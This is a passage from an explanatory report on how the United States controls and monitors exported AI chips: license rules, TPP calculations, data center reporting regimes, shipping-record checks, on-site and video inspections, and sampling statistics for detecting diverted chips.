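# Monitoring exported AI chips and third-party access to them under US rules

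## What is controlled, and who holds an exported chip

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips. The stated aim of the first rules was to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons models and advanced AI. An export restriction applies when goods leave the country, but an AI chip keeps working for years afterwards. Its owner can sell it, ship it to another country or rent it out by the hour to a customer on another continent. The restriction's success depends on these later events, few of which US officials see directly. Monitoring here means any way of learning what happens to exported chips, including reports from data center operators, inspections, technical checks of a chip's location and audits of who rents which chips.

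### The agency, the acts and the license

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the agency's budget as modest and its technology as outdated. They doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap between its resources and its responsibilities.

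The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the EAR to every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made items that contain US components or derive from US technology. Whether a covered item needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

Three acts matter for a chip:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
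- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country.

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a server from California. The delivery is an export, even if the server passes through Japan on the way. If the company later sends the server to Thailand, that is a reexport. If it sells the server to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Someone who rents time on the server over a network never takes possession of it, so renting has needed its own rules.

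BIS defines a license as authority it issues for an export, reexport or other regulated activity. The definition excludes license exceptions, which are standing permissions in the EAR for anyone who meets their conditions. BIS also publishes how it will review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it will probably deny the application, while under "case-by-case" review it weighs each application on its facts.

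### What counts as knowledge

Many duties under the EAR depend on what a person knew about the buyer, the destination or the use. BIS defines "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. It includes positive knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen, and also "an awareness of a high probability" that it is so or will happen. BIS infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them.

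In its guidance, BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest goods may be going to an improper user, use or place. A red flag triggers a duty to inquire, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, and an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. If an order raised no red flags, the seller has little legal reason to keep monitoring the chips after delivery. But a seller who does monitor them and learns that a customer's last shipment has disappeared can hardly claim ignorance when the same customer orders again.

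### Measuring a chip

The EAR sort goods by classification number. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which the technical notes to 3A090 define as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the step that makes up most of the work in a neural network. Chip makers usually count it as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. With a figure taken from a data sheet, the formula therefore shortens to

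TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, shows how easily the sum goes wrong. In its data sheet Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the SXM version, a module for large AI servers. Multiplying by 16 gives 31,664, which is twice the correct answer. The figure carries an asterisk, and in another version of the sheet Nvidia (2024) explains that starred speeds assume "sparsity" and are half as high without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and TPP leaves it out. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, and

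989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. Where bit lengths give different results, the highest counts. The PCIe version of the H100, a card for ordinary servers, has a TPP of only 12,104. When BIS rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, it set the main threshold at 4,800 TPP, with a lower one for chips that have high performance relative to their silicon area. Both versions of the H100 are well above the main threshold.

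TPP also adds up across chips. According to a copy of the EAR that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, an applicant for a license to ship AI chips had to state the total TPP for each item, summed chip by chip. The remote access rule of November 2026 also uses a total. It applies to rented chips totaling more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 SXM H100s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP measures capacity and doesn't show how much a chip is used. An H100 that sits idle for a year has the same TPP as one that trains a model day and night.

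### Countries and headquarters

The chip rules single out Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and usually name Macau alongside them. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is in the group.

A rule that looked only at the shipping address would be easy to get around. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency cited credible reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled countries to buy chips. BIS had already responded with a headquarters test. Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the buying company itself is. (The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership.)

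In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing, moved the test for the most powerful chips from one section of the EAR to another. Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and exporters began asking whether the older test still applied. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that it did. The agency added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing their chips.

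Because of the headquarters test, monitors cannot tell from a chip's location alone whether its sale was lawful. If two companies on the same floor of a Tokyo office block order the same server, it may be that only one of them needs a license.

### One chip and its holders

Nvidia designs the H100 and can sell it directly to an end customer, to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through a distributor. Nvidia knows its buyer in this first sale and is liable for that sale. But Avellar and Grunewald write that neither Nvidia nor a server builder is liable for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless the company has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Diversion means moving a chip to a place, user or use that its authorization does not allow.

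The server builder typically installs the chip in a machine that holds four or eight of them, and knows where it sends the machine. If the machine leaves the United States, the exporter is the person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control the shipment. The exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details with the government before it leaves. A forwarder or another agent may hold the machine for part of the journey without being the customer.

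Chips become harder to track once they reach distributors. The few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly smaller and spread around the world. The distributor knows which reseller bought a machine, and the reseller knows who bought it next, but Nvidia may never learn who that buyer is.

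A foreign reseller is still bound by the EAR, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, while a criminal case needs an indictment by the Justice Department and then an arrest or extradition. Finding a violation is harder, which is a problem for a system that depends on deterrence. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips through a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators would need the company's records and possibly a visit to its premises.

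The chip then goes to a data center, whose owner and operator can be different companies, as when an investor buys the servers and hires a specialist to run them. Of everyone in the chain, the operator is best placed to confirm where a chip is, because it can read the serial number at the rack. But the EAR's ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. An exception is Data Center VEU, an approval that lets a vetted data center receive chips without a license for each shipment. Its holders must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other sites, BIS can consult license applications and export filings, which show how much has been exported over time but not what is in the building today.

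An owner or operator who sells or moves the chip without a required license is liable for that reexport or transfer. Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer to get a license if the data center begins to supply significant computing to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Morrison Foerster notes that it makes no difference whether the company now holding the chip took part in the original sale. (Following an executive order, the agency now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.)

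The cloud customer never holds the chip and may not know which building it is in, but it knows what work it sends there. The operator knows who signed the contract and, from its billing records, how many hours of which chips the customer used. If the customer resells that time or runs a service for its own clients, the operator may know nothing about the people who ultimately use the chips. BIS's new rule covers "direct or indirect access", so those people count in determining whether a license is required. Suppliers and data centers are still responsible for getting the license, even though they are furthest from those users.

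### Where, who and for what

Avellar and Grunewald sort monitoring methods by what they establish: where the chip is (end-location), who acquires it or has access to it (end-user), and what they do with it (end-use). Knowing one of these often doesn't settle the others. A technical check may place an H100 in a data center in Norway without revealing whether the tenant's ultimate parent is in Oslo or Shenzhen. Company registers may show who owns the tenant, but not what the tenant is running.

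The chips' location, their user and their use can each decide whether a license is necessary. Location matters because some destinations need a license for any buyer, and the user matters because of the headquarters test. Use matters because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, from the remote access rule. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent many chips to suggest products to shoppers without a license under that rule, but training a large language model on the same chips would require one.

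The sources also differ in how current they are. An export filing describes a shipment as it left. A report due twice a year may be months out of date. A check of signal delay can be nearly current, but it covers only a chip that is switched on and connected.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari argued that the chip controls rely on several abilities they did not themselves provide: checking users and uses after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted parties from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud or by combining weaker chips. The remote access rule has since required chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers. This is a real change, but it leaves much of the investigation to companies that earn money from the sale.

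### US instruments, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- October 25, 2023: BIS published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with new performance thresholds, more countries and the headquarters test.
- October 2, 2024: BIS created Data Center VEU.
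- December 5, 2024: BIS revised its controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 15, 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due from May 15.
- January 16, 2025: BIS added checks on chip designers and their orders in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
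- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review, on conditions, for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips bound for China and Macau, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- May 31, 2026: BIS confirmed that the headquarters test was still in force.
- November 19, 2026: The remote access rule took effect, with formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and new license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

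## Reports and limits for approved data centers

In October 2024, BIS offered to let data centers receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment if they disclosed their customers, security and stock of chips and agreed to admit US officials. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out the terms of this status, called Data Center Validated End User (VEU).

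BIS already had a VEU program for other goods, whose approved recipients included a Boeing composites factory in Tianjin, China. The new status was for data centers in countries where AI chips needed a license, except D:5 countries, which include China. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS argued that the change would reduce the licensing burden. A data center would meet strict requirements once, and exporters could then ship under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses. BIS expected ten applications.

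### The application

Either the data center or a company that planned to ship to it could apply for approval. The application had to list the data center's current and potential customers unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. The applicant also described any business with organizations on US restricted-party lists, such as the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that face special license requirements. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application.

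Much of the rest of the application concerned security. For each location, the applicant explained who could enter the building, who could log in to the machines and how it would investigate incidents. It also supplied a plan for logging and monitoring activity, and a technology control plan that stated how much computing the various end uses required. A cloud provider also had to explain how it managed its tenants' identities and access.

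Officials could compare later reports with these plans. If an applicant wrote that a bank needed 500 chips for fraud detection, and two years later the bank was using 5,000, BIS would have a reason to ask why.

The agencies also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A company could not give these assurances itself. Its national government had to discuss them with the Commerce and State Departments, so even a well-run data center might have to wait for talks between governments.

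BIS treated everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact. The company had to report any material change promptly, both during the review and after approval.

### The approval letter and the twice-yearly report

If the agencies agreed, BIS sent a letter listing the goods the data center could receive and any conditions, which it tailored to the risk. These could include security measures, inspections and limits on the computing power supplied to customers of concern. BIS also promised to publish each authorization holder's name, location and eligible goods in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 of the EAR.

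Before its first shipment to a data center, an exporter had to get the center's written certification about end use and compliance. The approval holder could later move chips to another of its approved sites in the same country, but needed separate permission to send them abroad.

Twice a year, the data center then reported to BIS:

- its current inventory of chips and other goods received under the approval
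- the dates on which they arrived, and who received them
- how it was using its computing power
- its current customers, with a description of each one's use

The report for January through June was due on July 15, and the one for July through December on the following January 15. A server that arrived on June 28 would appear in a report within about two weeks, but one that arrived on July 1 might not appear for about six and a half months. The information also aged after BIS received it, so on January 14 the agency's latest inventory could still be the one for June 30.

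Each report had to cover a full half year, but the rule required a list of "current" customers. An operator could interpret that as excluding a company that rented thousands of chips in February and left in May.

BIS could partly check the inventory against other records. Companies that reexported chips to approved data centers reported twice a year the quantity and value of the chips they sent to each one. Exporters in the United States filed the usual details of their shipments. If these records showed 10,000 chips going to a data center that listed 8,000, BIS could ask about the difference. But the reporting rule didn't mention serial numbers, so an operator that had sold 2,000 chips could still list all 10,000, and the totals would agree.

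The duty to admit inspectors mattered more than its place near the end of the rule suggests, because an inspector could find discrepancies that no comparison of paperwork would show, such as 8,000 chips where the operator had listed 10,000. Applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who could also visit before approval. Holders had to open their records, on site if necessary, whenever BIS asked.

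The duty to report material changes promptly could give BIS more current information from an honest operator, but an operator secretly diverting chips would be unlikely to report it.

### Universal and national approvals

Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule made the status much more important. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement for the most powerful AI chips to the whole world, partly to give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. It also created several ways to export chips without individual licenses and split Data Center VEU into two kinds.

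A company could apply for a universal approval if it, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners. Ten of the partners were EU members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. This single approval let the company build data centers anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau.

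Each national approval covered one country. Companies from anywhere outside D:5 and Macau could apply, but only where the host government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the approval.

When several companies shared a data center, BIS required the owner of the chips to apply. If another company operated the chips, that company needed its own approval, so BIS could hold both the owner and the operator to the conditions.

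The new reports contained less than the 2024 version. BIS dropped the description of how the data center used its computing power and required a customer list only from holders of national approvals. A large US cloud company with a universal approval would have reported its chips without naming its customers, even though the rule was meant to reveal end users and end uses. BIS presumably trusted those companies more, and it could still demand their records.

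BIS also added two codes to the federal system for export filings. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice about that system, assigned C76 to shipments for universal holders and C77 to those for national holders. Officials could have used these codes to identify the shipments and compare them with the holders' reports.

### The limits, in H100s

The limits for universal holders were shares of a company's total AI computing power, which included chips owned by its parents and subsidiaries:

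- No more than 25% could be outside the United States and the 18 partners.
- No more than 7% could be in any single country outside that group.
- A company headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of its total there.

National holders had a fixed limit in TPP, the EAR's measure of computing power, for each country where they held an approval. It rose every quarter until 2027. Dividing by 15,832, the TPP of an SXM H100, gives the approximate number of chips:

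| Period | Limit per company, per country (TPP) | H100s, about |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
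| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The results are so close to round numbers that BIS probably started from a count of H100s. Each figure is the maximum total a company could have installed at that time, including what it already had. BIS meant to keep these companies' clusters about a year, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

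In most countries outside the partner group, buyers without an approval shared a total limit of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presumptively approve licenses until a country reached its limit, then deny them. If the country's government gave suitable security assurances, BIS could double the limit. National holders' chips didn't count toward the country's limit, and several holders could operate in the same country, each with its own limit. By 2027, one holder could have had more than six times as many chips as all the buyers who shared the country's limit.

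BIS wrote that it hoped the country limits would encourage companies to qualify for VEU status. An operator that wanted tens of thousands of chips would have had a strong reason to accept the reports and inspections.

An exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The limit covered purchases from all suppliers combined. Each supplier had little way of knowing what the others had sold and relied on the buyer's certification that the new order wouldn't take the total over the limit.

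BIS planned to measure the country limit by adding up the chips it had licensed, using the purchase orders that applicants now had to submit. Chips that were lost, broken, moved or resold no longer counted, which makes sense for a limit on installed computing power. But a national holder close to its own limit could then make room for more chips by reporting that some had failed. Holders had to account for such losses in their reports, but BIS would have needed an inspection or evidence of disposal to tell a broken chip from one that had gone to another buyer.

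### Testing a planned site

Suppose a US cloud company has a universal approval and owns 400,000 H100s. It keeps 250,000 in the United States, 80,000 in Ireland and Japan, 25,000 in India, 25,000 in Brazil and 20,000 in Malaysia. It wants to buy another 12,000 for a new site in Malaysia, which would bring its total to 412,000.

| Limit | H100s after the new site | Share of 412,000 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
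| At most 50% outside the United States | 162,000 | 39.3% | Within the limit |
| At most 25% outside the partner group | 82,000 | 19.9% | Within the limit |
| At most 7% in Malaysia | 32,000 | 7.8% | Over the limit |

The planned site is too large to meet the 7% limit. The company could add about 8,600 H100s in Malaysia instead of 12,000. It could also keep the plan and buy about 45,200 more for its US data centers. That would bring its total to 457,200, and the 32,000 in Malaysia would be just under 7% of it.

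Under the second solution, a company with more chips in the United States may place more abroad, which creates a problem for monitors. BIS could compare the overseas figure with export filings, but chips sold within the United States have none. A company that overstated its US stock would raise all its overseas limits at once, and officials would have to look for the error in its domestic records.

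A Malaysian operator with a national approval could have installed all 32,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025, when its limit was about 40,000. The percentage limit would stop the US company from installing that many in Malaysia.

A universal holder also had to tell BIS about a new data center 180 days before any chips went there, so that the agency could add the site to the EAR. While it waited for the published list to change, it could show exporters its approval letter. It had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the approval. BIS would have learned of these plans before the chips moved, much earlier than from a report on the previous half year.

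### Security and monitoring duties

The detailed duties were in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, a new set of guidelines with 19 numbered paragraphs. They applied to both kinds of holder, with a few exceptions.

Supplement No. 10 added a second report on chips, due on February 1 and August 1. The twice-yearly reports from the 2024 rule were still due in January and July. The new report covered the holder and all its parents and subsidiaries, facility by facility. The holder had to state how many chips of each type it had bought, moved and installed, along with losses and resales.

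Read literally, the count of installed chips left out every country outside the partner group, where BIS was most concerned about diversion. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the next item required a breakdown of total computing power everywhere except D:5 countries and Macau.

The holder also had to monitor its own compliance, keep records of this for five years, give them to BIS on request, and notify BIS if it failed to meet any requirement. It had to log use of the data center, including use of outside companies' programming interfaces and of fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further. BIS had removed computing use from the regular report, but these logs might have let officials reconstruct it later. The supplement did not specify a format or level of detail, so the logs' value would depend on what the operator chose to record.

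The holder and the chip supplier had to prepare a security plan for shipments that established a chain of custody, with protection against theft and tampering and an inventory check on arrival. The holder had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering. At the end of a chip's life, the holder had to follow a disposal procedure that others could verify.

Data centers had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security program for cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. The holder also had to install hardware and software mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering, and prepare procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

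Staff needed vetting before they could enter the data center unescorted. Holders were to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau. People who had worked for companies headquartered there needed further checks. Holders also had to report ownership stakes and debts linked to those places, except for some very small investments in publicly traded companies.

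The outside assessor's yearly attestation covered security standards, but the supplement did not require the assessor to certify the self-reported number of chips in the twice-yearly reports, so a data center could pass its security audit and still submit a false count.

Applicants for a national approval also had to explain how they could verify that chips remained in the approved country. BIS suggested using signal travel times to nearby secure servers. This was an early official mention of location checking, though applicants only had to describe their ability to do it.

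### The burden and the 2025 decision

BIS estimated that the AI Diffusion Rule would add 800 submissions. It put the time for one application at 29.6 minutes, an average for its general application system. That figure is a poor guide to an operator's total workload, because guards, staff vetting, yearly assessments and a worldwide chip inventory would take far more effort than the form.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, and some of the security duties from January 2026. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler instructed the agency not to enforce it in the meantime.

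BIS called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation", in a statement quoted in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block. BIS promised a much simpler replacement. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

The text readily supports the complaint about complexity, since a universal holder would have had to follow two reporting calendars, two notice periods and three percentage limits. The damage to innovation is harder to judge because BIS never enforced the limits and companies never had to build around them.

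When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, it argued that chips could be diverted from any country, and that some risk remained even with an approved user in an allied country with strong export controls. A worldwide license requirement would let officials examine doubtful sales and attach conditions to safer ones. This argument doesn't depend on the exact limits. BIS could have kept the inventory reports and dropped the percentage limits, or set a single reporting calendar. Instead, it declined to enforce any of the rule, and so gave up the additional reports along with the limits.

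The press release did not remove the rule from the regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework, but a replacement was slow to arrive. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, then withdrew it in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News.

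The rescission became formal with the remote access rule on November 19, 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*.

### Who was approved, and what remains

It is unclear whether any data center ever obtained the status. BIS was to add each approved data center to Supplement No. 7, so any approval should have appeared there publicly. BIS forecast ten applications, and the filing system had codes C76 and C77 ready for shipments to approved holders, but neither shows that any data center was approved.

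Morrison Foerster writes that the November 2026 rule removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions. BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which is for private companies that develop, produce or store AI chips outside D:5 countries and Macau. The January 2025 version required users of this exception to count the chips entering and leaving each facility and update those records at least every six months. The exception doesn't cover chips used to train AI models, so its records can't replace reports from working data centers.

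The status of Data Center VEU is less certain. BIS created it in a separate rule in October 2024, so rescinding the 2025 rule would not necessarily abolish it. If the 2024 wording is back in force, any approved data center must again describe how its customers use its computing power. Under the 2025 wording, a universal holder would not have to list its customers.

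## Shipping records, inspections and what they have missed

For a data center without VEU status or special license conditions, BIS's main sources of information are shipping documents and an occasional visit. The documents are easy to check and cover every declared export. A visit takes far more effort, but it can show whether the chips are there.

### Following a shipment on paper

Suppose a US server builder sells 100 servers to a buyer in Malaysia. The records start with a purchase order, an invoice and a statement of who will use the servers and for what. The export filing goes into the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see the filing, but the public can't.

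The carrier then issues an air waybill, or a bill of lading for sea freight, that lists the contents and the parties. Its tracking data show the route. The receiving warehouse logs how many servers arrive.

Avellar and Grunewald propose taking a random sample of exported chips and comparing all these records. The license, order, invoice and export filing should agree on the parties, quantities and destination, and the carrier's and warehouse's records should show that the same goods arrived. If the invoice lists 100 servers and the warehouse logged 90, the difference has to be explained. BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically it does. They think language models could do much of the reading.

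Document checks stop some shipments. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) describes Taiwanese indictments over servers worth $4 million to $5 million each. Authorities intercepted 56 of the 64 servers on the Japanese route because of problems with their documents, but the other eight got through. A total of 74 servers allegedly reached China, including those sent by other routes.

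The records usually end with a reseller. If the Malaysian buyer is a data center, the warehouse log may come from the building where the servers will run, but a reseller's log shows only that the servers reached the reseller. Trucking them from there to another Malaysian firm produces no US export filing, and a smuggler is unlikely to apply for the license through which BIS would learn of the next sale.

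Avellar and Grunewald limit document checks to confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Even then, a company can forge documents or hide its owners. The records also go out of date quickly. A warehouse log may accurately record the arrival of servers but not show that they left a month later.

### How BIS makes a visit

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. A pre-license check takes place before a shipment and looks at the buyer, while a post-shipment verification looks for the goods afterwards. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) divides the process into five steps:

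1. A specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes a check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. The officer visits the end user, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result within five days and recommends a rating, which a supervisor reviews.
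5. After a bad or inconclusive result, the specialist puts the parties on a watch list. A bad result should also lead to an investigation, and an inconclusive one to a nomination for BIS's public Unverified List.

A "favorable" rating means the user is complying with the license and the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or couldn't be found.

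The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Few of the goods would have been AI chips, but BIS uses the same procedure for them. Officers rated 544 of the 676 checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The unverified checks, about one in seven, left BIS unsure what had happened to the goods.

Some weaknesses arose before anyone traveled to do an inspection. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. One looked for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years, long enough for a server to have had several owners. Most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the document that sets BIS's targeting priorities.

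Specialists also didn't always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable result. BIS had opened 290 cases involving exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven, but such cases generally take four to five years.

In a report on China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS managers had not made sure that the open post-shipment verifications the office reviewed had taken place. This lapse matters more for AI chips now that BIS considers licenses for H200s bound for China.

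### Counting chips in a data center

Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection designed for AI chips. Before the visit, the company supplies its export license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and records of the chips' arrival. It also names the employees who will meet the inspectors.

On site, the inspectors check those employees' identities, compare the number of chips with the records, read the serial numbers of a random sample and confirm that the equipment works. They take photographs that record the time and place, then write a report listing any discrepancies and what the company should do about them.

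Inspectors first need to know which chips a data center should have, but most data centers don't have to keep an inventory log. Even without a log, an inspector may notice that a building is too small for the chips it supposedly holds. Serial numbers can be false, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest a slower second test that verifies a running chip's identity cryptographically.

An inspection gives BIS current information, at least for that day. It is less useful if the operator has weeks to prepare, and the second step of BIS's own procedure normally gives notice. Avellar and Grunewald would allow unannounced visits, though the host government might not welcome them.

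### Video checks and return requests

A remote video inspection uses fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches nuclear material this way, keeping its cameras in containers that reveal tampering. For a data center, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to be within view of another and able to prove where its recordings came from. Inspectors would also ask staff to perform unscripted actions, because a company might otherwise substitute AI-generated video.

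If fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might choose an aisle, ask the employee to open a particular server and compare the serial numbers inside with the inventory. This needs less equipment than permanent monitoring and suits a single follow-up check.

Under a return request, BIS would choose a serial number at random, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chip and send it back. A chip in another country would probably miss the deadline.

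Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data center much, because operators already replace broken ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend a spare. But BIS would first need a registry of chips and their owners, and US embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

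They rate the methods as follows:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
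| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer could get around a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone. Avellar and Grunewald say that the ratings are their own judgments and that they did not test the methods. The high rating for return requests is especially uncertain because no export control agency has tried them.

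All these methods start from a chip or site that officials already know about. The IAEA once focused on inspecting known facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, an inspector in Malaysia may discover that 500 chips are missing but not learn where they went.

### How many serial numbers to check

An inspector doesn't need to check every chip. Suppose export records show 10,000 chips at a data center and 5% of them have gone. The inspector draws serial numbers at random from those records and asks the operator to produce each chip. The chance that any one chip is there is 0.95, so the chance that all *n* are there is about 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is the missing share, then

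chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 serial numbers, the chance is 64%. With 60, it is 95%.

| Share of chips missing | 20 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sixty checks would work about as well in a data center with 100,000 chips as in one with 10,000, provided the same share of chips were missing. The same arithmetic applies to return requests.

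The source of the serial numbers matters much more. If the inspector picks chips from the racks, every chip in the sample is present, so even a sample of 1,000 won't reveal the missing ones. A dishonest operator could also leave the missing chips off its own inventory, so the serial numbers have to come from records of what the data center received.

A missing chip is also weak evidence of diversion by itself. At the annual replacement rate of 0.45%, a data center with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 in a year. If nobody updated the records, a sample of 60 would have a 24% chance of including at least one of the replaced chips. The inspector would need to see proof of what happened to the missing chip.

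The formula holds only if inspectors always recognize a missing chip. If they overlooked half of the missing chips in their sample, their chance of finding one in 60 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. If the operator could deceive them every time, a larger sample wouldn't help.

### The Super Micro case

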